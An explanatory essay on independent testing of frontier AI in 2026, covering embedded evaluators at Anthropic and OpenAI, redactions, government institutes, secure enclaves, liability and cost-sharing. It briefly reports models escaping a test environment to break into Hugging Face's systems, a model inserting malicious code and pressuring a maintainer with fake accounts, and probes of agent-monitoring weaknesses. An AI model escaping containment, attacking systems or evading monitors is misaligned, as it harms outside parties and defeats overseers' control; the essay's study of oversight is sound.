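METR's terms varied even between projects for the same company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was produced under an older arrangement that gave Anthropic a veto.

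| METR's work in 2026 | Companies | Company's power over the public text | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, but none could veto the report | Flagged only those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, published in October | Anthropic | Could veto publication and redact any part | Anthropic made none |
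| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, August to October | Anthropic | Could redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The company with the most control over the text made no redactions, but that review used only Anthropic's internal risk report. The autumn assessment drew on extensive confidential data, and an evaluator that sees more confidential material will also have more to leave out.

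METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the autumn assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

On 5 December 2026, METR's homepage featured the Anthropic assessment but no second joint report. A second joint exercise could still be under way, since METR published the first joint report about nine weeks after the assessment ended. At that pace, it would not publish the results of an assessment that ended in late November until the end of January 2027.

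## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

For its four-company report, METR tested models and questioned staff but did not join any company's workforce. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access meant to resemble an employee's. This arrangement needs no shared facility, and the model does not have to be moved. But each developer has to host its own evaluators, so there may be less cost to share.

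### The July incident and the September pledges

In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

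Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Outside evaluators have usually received the final version shortly before release, by which time the company's staff may have been using earlier versions for a while. The danger also depends on factors outside the model, such as whether the company monitors all its agents and how it responds to a warning.

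In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Then, on 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it says companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, this pledge is weaker than Altman's, because a company can hire an independent auditor and show the auditor very little.

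### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR staff received company equipment and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic likened them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. METR publishes its results. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto them.

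Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic's share would be about 14 times what METR raised in the six months to August. The announcement says that embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, but that there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report.

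### OpenAI's four agreements

A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research and METR are evaluators that had already worked with the company, Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the assessors may publish independently, although the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each assessor's subject is narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

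| Evaluator and host | Scope | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
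| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and correcting training runs | Models' internal workings | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts | Saved versions, test results and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A few models with their raw reasoning, plus selected tests and past transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on models used only inside the company |

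Apollo can talk to OpenAI's researchers but cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this term from Apollo's announcement. The term prevents an employee's careless remark from becoming a published finding, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of an awkward fact. Apollo may tell readers when that happens and how it limits the conclusions.

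Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the ban on publishing results for internal-only models. Transluce will examine at least one such model during its six weeks at OpenAI, which were due to start in early December, but the public report will not mention any serious fault it finds in such a model. This gap matters because internal models attacked Hugging Face. Transluce will still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions to the same committee.

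OpenAI approves each staff member Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a place to work.

### OpenAI's pledge and its pilot

OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase that fulfils its commitments under the White House Accord. It says it gives each assessor the resources their evaluation needs, including some that its own researchers use. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI may well have met its Accord commitments but finds the terms well short of what Altman promised on 12 September. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable.

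Two of the evaluators say their access is limited. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Apollo thinks its access is too limited for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article also cites researchers at Nightingale who fear that Apollo will be unable to reach a definitive result.

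Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly as essential to the deal. That right matters because a reader who knows that Apollo saw only part of one training run will not mistake its report for a finding that the whole company is safe.

OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's pledge, but it still has time. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. No one forced OpenAI to start with four outside groups, as Mowshowitz acknowledges.

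### How much faster research is moving at Anthropic

METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the most detailed result of this kind of access so far. If AI helps build its successors, stronger models could arrive faster than anyone can test them. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with clear criteria for success. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times the earlier rate.

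One basis for this estimate was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR could plot unreleased models by the date most Anthropic staff gained access to them. Outsiders see only launches, so they may miss a model that the company uses for months but never sells.

The index gave METR several possible answers:

- In the main analysis, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
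- Other reasonable choices, such as different assumptions about how difficult the tasks were, gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- An analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. The earlier Anthropic scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score, not about which models to include, so it makes the result look more precise than it is.

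METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the speed-up. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, but stressed that this estimate was subjective. If Anthropic's progress has doubled, the estimate implies that without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed.

Anthropic's staff disagreed on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

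The answer of 12 and the estimate of two can both be right. Suppose half the time on a project goes to programming, which AI makes 12 times faster, and half goes to waiting for training runs, which AI does not speed up. The project then takes about 54% of its original time, making it about 1.8 times as fast.

### What Anthropic removed

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that such details could speed up other developers. This is plausible, because a rival that learned which bottleneck had held Anthropic back, and how Anthropic dealt with it, would know where to spend its money.

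The same facts are also commercially valuable. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, cited both safety and commercial sensitivity as reasons for the redactions in a letter of 4 December to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Because both reasons apply to the same material, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic would have released more of it if safety had been the only concern. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, but would not give the committee the unredacted report.

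METR could still publish its main conclusions, its ranges and the reasons it might be wrong. It could also disclose a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

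METR also disclosed weaknesses in the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without the same conflict reviewed their work. METR warned that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

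In an earlier review, more of the evidence was public, so readers could follow METR's criticism of Anthropic and judge its argument for themselves. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic's staff survey proved little, because the sample was small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because its own tests and other evidence supported the same conclusion.

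METR began the November assessment two months before Anthropic announced its October terms. METR says that for this work Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one described in October. METR's later reports will show how much difference the narrower right makes.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September, the same day as the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations called for common terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton was among the signatories. So was Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce. Evaluators like Transluce would gain work and access under these conditions, but they also know from experience which restrictions cause problems. The letter sets five minimum conditions:

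- Independence: developers should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on the findings.
- Variety: each developer should host several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Transparency: evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak directly to the developer's board. Redaction should be time-limited and protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.
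- Protection: evaluators need safeguards against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.
- Access: evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments can see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Anthropic's October terms for METR come close to meeting the condition on access, but OpenAI's terms do not. OpenAI does well on variety, since its four assessors have different skills.

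Large or closely connected firms may find it harder to be independent. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it may well have other dealings with the developers it evaluates. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

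However, the conditions might not have prevented the November redactions. Anthropic could argue that details of how it speeds up research are critical intellectual property, and that keeping them from rivals protects public safety. A stricter rule would need to specify who judges such claims, because a developer that judges its own could use the exception to withhold most of the evidence.

### Depth and security against secrets and staff time

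Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI policy research centre, make the fullest case for embedding evaluators. Evaluators on site can use sensitive systems under physical security controls, so less material has to be sent to outside computers. METR's two security incidents in 2026 show why developers might prefer this. Evaluators also learn how the company works and can follow up a surprising result without negotiating a new agreement each time.

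The earliest trials support the claim about depth. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. The employee could not have done this through a public connection to the model, because the weaknesses were in the systems around it.

An evaluator working inside a company sees more of its secrets, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers vet and supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they take off site, and require cooling-off periods. These precautions protect the developer, but close supervision could make employees less frank with evaluators.

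Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. They say a developer should refuse access only for a specific reason, which it should give to the evaluator, and should publish a plan for dealing with the findings. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are only a start by that standard. Continuous work suits a company that changes its models every few months, but it takes more of everyone's time.

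### Costs that repeat and costs that developers could share

In the mast example, four operators split the cost of a site and each paid for its own radio equipment. With embedded evaluation, each company has to bear much more of the cost itself, as with the radio equipment. Every developer has to provide desks, secure computers and computing time, vet the visitors, and spare staff to answer their questions. The evaluators also have to learn each company's systems from scratch.

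METR has run similar monitoring tests at two rival companies, which allows a rough comparison. The first took one person three weeks at Anthropic. For the second, METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI. The second test therefore took twice as much labour, although METR already had experience with the method. That experience may still have saved some work, since the systems and scope differed, but it did not remove the need for weeks of work at each company.

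Longer assessments increase the amount of repeated work. Apollo's pilot comes to 24 person-months if all six people work on it full-time. Repeating it at four companies would take 96 person-months, or eight years of one person's work, not counting the time to write a comparison. Few people can do this work, and that shortage may matter more than the money.

Developers can still share what evaluators prepare beforehand. Charnock and colleagues recommend contract templates, so that companies do not each have to draft an agreement from scratch. The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard, AEF-1, for the conditions of an evaluation, and Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI. Evaluators could also reuse their training, interview questions, testing software and report formats. With a common report format, readers could see at once that METR had broader access at Anthropic than Transluce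 had at OpenAI.

Developers could also pool the money. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture itself. A common fund would change who pays but not reduce the number of people each company has to host.

Evaluators are the hardest part to share. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can use what it learns about testing at one company when it works at the other, but it must not pass on either company's secrets. Cooling-off periods would reduce the risk of leaks but require more evaluators. An evaluator who spends three months at each company could make four visits a year. If the contract requires a three-month wait before entering a rival, the same person could make only two, and the evaluator's employer would need twice as many people for the same number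 of visits.

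## Publicly funded testing: government institutes and secure facilities

Donors pay for most of METR's work, and Anthropic and OpenAI bear much of the cost of hosting evaluators. A government can instead pay for staff, computers and secure premises to test several developers' models, much as the UK government pays for masts in total not-spots. Developers then don't have to agree on how to split the cost. But they still own the models, and the UK and US testing institutes depend on them for access.

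### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of the UK government's science department and dates from November 2023. An estimate from early 2026 put its budget at about £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) implies a slightly lower budget of about £60 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is nearly two years' funding at £66 million a year, but the announcement does not specify the period it covers.

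Some of what the institute produces is easy to share, such as Inspect, its free software for running and scoring tests. Inspect is popular with other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want it to become the industry standard so that new testing firms would not have to build their own tools. The government would have to keep maintaining Inspect, but each extra user would cost almost nothing.

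The institute also tests secret models before release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and only new legislation could give it that power. Testing time can also be short. According to Charnock and colleagues, the institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The institute and the developer also largely settle in private what the institute may publish about an unreleased model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and that the public rarely sees the terms.

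The institute also tests models whose weights are public. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Testing a closed model early can therefore give a government a few months' warning before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

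### Seventeen days without new American models

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes another reason, "Because they're American companies".

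*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that it was also the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes this as a softer stance on international safety work.

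The institute regained access after 17 days, more than twice as long as it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A delay of that length could use up all the time available for testing before a launch.

The UK government had a much stronger position with the mobile operators because they needed British spectrum licences. OpenAI and Anthropic need no such licence, and the US government can ask them to stop cooperating. Parliament could require tests before a model is sold in the UK, but such a law would be hard to apply to a model that a company uses only inside its American offices. Internal models can also be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

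### The US centre

The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year. METR raised about seven times as much in six months, and Anthropic alone expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its work with Accenture.

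OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the centre access to new models before and after release. That November, the centre and the UK institute published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agreements are voluntary, and the centre has had a weak legal basis. In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to establish the centre by statute and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

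Early in 2025 the centre tried something close to a shared testing facility when it authorised a private company, Scale AI, to test models on its behalf, using criteria the two would write together. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, a developer could have its model tested once and then send the results to safety institutes around the world. This opened government-backed testing to smaller companies and spared each institute from repeating the work. But developers could choose whether to share their results, so the institutes might see mainly the favourable ones.

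Scale AI published DualChem, its first benchmark under the CAISSI partnership, in October 2026. DualChem is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a separate programme that grades models on private data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the data private makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The programme mostly measures how well models perform, but a government could run private safety tests in the same way.

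By August 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress were asking why. The government had completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models that month but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not see the terms of the testing or its results.

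The centre has also lacked a permanent leader for months. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. According to ABC News, critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

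Public funding removes one conflict of interest, because the tester does not depend on the developer for income. It can introduce another if the government wants its own country's companies to do well. A public laboratory may also still depend on developers for resources. The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is to receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

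### Who controlled the joint tests

Government institutes also test models together. Their international network has published the results of three joint exercises. In the first, held in November 2024, the US, the UK and Singapore ran three benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. One benchmark covered 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

The second exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and safety in ten languages. For the language tests, Singapore ran more than 6,000 translated prompts on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks.

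The first two exercises showed that governments can share test questions and methods. Because Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma all have public weights, the governments did not have to solve the harder problem of sharing access to a secret model.

Adan and colleagues examined what each of the network's ten members did in these exercises, using four headings:

- Power covers two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, money and access to models.
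- Access means the terms on which an evaluator can use these resources, such as how long it may use them and whether it runs the model itself.
- Adequacy means whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place where people will use the model.
- Independence means whether the evaluator can choose its subject, run and repeat the test, and publish the result without anyone else's approval.

The study found 29 cases of an institute taking part in an exercise. Public reports on the first exercise name only its leaders, so most members have records for two exercises.

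| Recorded role | Institutes |
|---|---|
| Helped lead all three exercises and ran models in each | Singapore and the UK |
| Helped lead one exercise and ran models in it | The US (first exercise) and Japan (second) |
| Ran models in the second and third exercises without leading either | Australia |
| Ran models in the third exercise only, without leading it | France, South Korea and the EU AI Office |
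| Took part in the second and third exercises, with no record of running a model | Canada and Kenya |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. In the third exercise, Singapore ran Kenya's ten new tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions. Money does not fully explain which institutes ran models, because there is no record of Canada, a rich country, running one either. Canada may have preferred to work on translation and analysis, and public reports may leave out some of what the smaller participants did.

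Control over scoring matters because the scores were often unreliable. AI models graded the agent tests and disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grading model. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya, which was best placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili, did not control the scoring. The study cannot show that this division of work caused the errors, but it probably made them harder to catch.

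Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects. Only two reached high independence, and in both the African team controlled the design and the resources. One of these used about 20 hours of grant-funded time on high-end processors, so independence need not be expensive. But neither team tested a developer's secret model. Adan and colleagues also acknowledge that the pattern follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run a test.

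The UK institute has its own staff and money and designs its own tests. But under the study's framework, an evaluator fully controls its resources only if a provider cannot withdraw them at will, so the institute had only partial control when it tested secret models. This weakness mattered during the 17 days without new American models.

For future joint exercises, the study recommends letting every participant access the models directly and lead at least one strand, including its scoring. Participants should also have written access terms lasting several years, and the right to publish separately and to reuse the tests they helped build. A facility shared by AI developers would need similar rules, because otherwise the developer that ran the computers and wrote the scoring software could end up judging its rivals.

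### Examining a model without taking it away

A developer can let a public institute test its model without giving the institute a copy of the weights. It can keep control of the model in several ways, each of which protects different secrets.

| Method | What it hides | What it still reveals | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled premises | Files and weights stay in the building | Whatever evaluators see and remember | Yes, including by embedded evaluators |
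| Remote queries | Weights stay on the developer's servers | Answers to the evaluator, and test questions to the developer | Yes, this is the usual method |
| Protected hardware | Weights from the evaluator, and test questions from the developer | The results that both sides agree to release | Not yet practical for large models at scale |

Secure facilities work best for material that people need to read and discuss, such as training records or security plans. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the evaluation team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the material for the evaluators. But a summary can leave out important details, and they would have no easy way to notice.

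With remote queries, the evaluator sends prompts to a model on the developer's servers. The connection can also allow some deeper tests, such as examining the model's internal signals, without letting the evaluator download the weights. But the developer's computers receive the questions. If the developer keeps them, they may end up in its next model's training data, which would soon make a shared test set useless. The evaluator also has to trust that the model answering the questions is the one the company will release.

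Protected hardware could solve both problems. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer's processor that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. A test would work roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test and on what results may leave the enclave.
2. The processor produces a signed record showing that this program, and no other, is running.
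3. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The enclave unlocks both, runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

The enclave hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. If it also releases a digital fingerprint of the model, anyone with access to the released version can check whether it is the model that was tested. Both sides still have to trust the processor's maker, and a flaw in the chip could expose the questions and the weights.

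Enclaves would be especially useful for test sets that are too dangerous to publish, like the AI Safety Fund's prompts on bacterial weapons. Several developers could have their models scored on the same questions without receiving a copy. Enclaves are less suitable for red teaming, because a red-teamer reads each answer before choosing the next attack, and each answer that leaves the enclave tells the evaluator more about the model.

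Charnock and colleagues think such tools must handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. Current enclaves, for example, require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Zero-knowledge proofs, which they also mention, prove mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data behind it. These also need more efficient software.

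Researchers broadly agree that deeper access allows better scrutiny and that secure facilities can provide this access with limited risk. They know ways to build such facilities, but much of what is possible has not been put into practice. Someone still has to decide how much access each kind of test needs, and engineers have to make the facilities' systems fast enough and integrate them with developers' own systems.

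Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit assurance. The fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, but the best current practice reaches only the first level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund the research needed to reach them. Public money makes sense because every developer and evaluator could use the resulting tools, and no single company has much reason to pay for a system that mainly helps outsiders check its claims.

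### Who answers for a test that goes wrong

According to the UK institute's October account, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project during a test in July 2026 and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyber misuse were off. The institute says the incident did no harm.

Such settings help testers see what a model can really do, but they also make an accident more dangerous. None of the secure access methods would have prevented this accident, because they keep the developer's secrets from evaluators and don't protect the software project from the model. A shared facility also has to control what its agents can reach.

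Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models have increased the pressure on governments to regulate AI. If a future incident does cause damage, the victim will need to know who must pay. The institute chooses the task and the computing environment, so it is often best placed to contain an agent. The developer knows more about how the model behaves and may have agreed to switch off its safeguards.

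Making either side pay the whole cost of testing would have drawbacks. If developers paid, they might refuse to switch safeguards off, and testers would learn less. If the institute paid, the money would come from taxpayers, because the institute is part of a government department. Developers would also have less reason to warn testers about a model's known faults.

One workable rule would be for the facility to compensate the victim first and then recover money from a developer that had withheld a relevant warning, so that outsiders would not have to work out which organisation made the mistake. Developers that only helped pay for the facility should not have to cover damage caused by a rival's model, just as each UK mobile operator is responsible only for its own coverage.

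Evaluators may also want legal protection. Brundage and colleagues support "safe harbours", rules that shield auditors and researchers who act in good faith, but only if auditors follow established good practice. They also want these rules to avoid a liability gap, in which a victim has nobody to claim compensation from. For a facility that tests agents, good practice should include limiting internet access, monitoring the agent while it works and having a quick way to stop it.

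Insurance could cover part of the cost, but insurers have asked governments to decide whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly. Until they do, a shared facility may find it hard to buy insurance for damage done by an agent it was testing.

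## Which cost-sharing terms carry over

The UK mobile operators shared rural masts because there were too few customers there to pay for them. The leading AI developers can afford outside testing, so cost does not explain why one of them would avoid it. METR had an operating budget of $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a database of nonprofits. Anthropic alone expects to spend about 24 times that amount each year on its work with Accenture.

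### Is safety testing like an unprofitable region?

The masts in total not-spots are a closer parallel to shared safety testing than the ones the operators paid for themselves. A walker whose emergency call gets through pays the operator nothing extra, so the mast can be worth more to the public than it earns. Testing may also benefit people who don't pay for it. If a test leads a developer to stop its model from helping people make a virus, everyone is safer, including people who never use or pay for the model.

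*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models this mathematically for organisations that make AI benchmarks. The benefit to society depends on how good the tests are, and the maker keeps only a fraction, α, of that benefit. Society gains from further spending until an extra dollar adds only a dollar of total benefit, but the maker stops earlier, when its own share of the added benefit falls to a dollar.

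Suppose that spending *I* million dollars on tests brings 20√*I* million dollars of benefit. Society does best if the maker spends $100 million. A maker that keeps half the benefit will stop at $25 million, and one that keeps a fifth will stop at $4 million. In this example, halving the maker's share cuts its spending by three-quarters.

Esposito and Zhang assume that α is less than one but do not measure it, and it probably varies a lot between tests. A developer keeps much of the benefit when a test finds a fault that would have annoyed its customers, but less when the harm would have fallen mainly on strangers.

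A large enough subsidy will persuade a mobile operator to build an unprofitable mast, because the operator loses at most what it spends on the mast. But a developer that expects a bad result may refuse a safety test even if someone else pays for all of it, because the result could delay a finished model and cost months of sales.

### Access, people and money

Apollo Research argues that outside testing can't be meaningful unless evaluators get the same access as employees. Events in 2026 support the view that access is scarcer than money. METR raised about $71 million in six months, but Anthropic still removed most of its best evidence from the November assessment. The UK AI Security Institute, with about £66 million a year, went 17 days without new American models.

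Brundage and colleagues think limited time and resources may be the biggest barrier to rigorous assessment. Evaluators have far less computing power, fewer staff and fewer specialised tools than the developers they test, and they rarely get more than a few weeks. However, the short time is partly an access problem, because the developer decides when testing can start.

The shortage of people is a separate problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on testing the most advanced AI for safety. If every leading developer asked for the deepest kind of audit at once, there would not be enough evaluators. More funding could fix this, but only over several years, as new people learn the job.

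Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out that even good access does not guarantee a useful result. For the leading developers, then, a cost-sharing deal is worth having mainly if it produces better tests and more evaluators. It would not by itself give those evaluators access.

Small developers are more like rural operators. A test set costs about the same to make whether the company using it earns $50 million or $50 billion. Brundage and colleagues warn that startups unable to afford even a basic audit might not launch their products. A law can exempt small developers, as Illinois does by requiring audits only of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls such thresholds imperfect but necessary and recommends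 that lawmakers be able to revise them. Letting small developers use a shared test set cheaply would reduce the need for exemptions.

### What pooling would save

Suppose four developers each spend 17 units on testing: 12 on things they could all use, such as test sets and secure premises, and 5 on work specific to their own model. Separately, they would spend 68 in total. If they shared the common items, they would pay for them only once and spend 12 + (4 × 5) = 32.

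If only 3 of the 17 is common and 14 is specific, pooling reduces the total only from 68 to 59. In general, the saving is (*n* − 1)*F*, where *n* is the number of developers and *F* is the common cost. Specific costs do not affect the saving, because every developer still pays its own.

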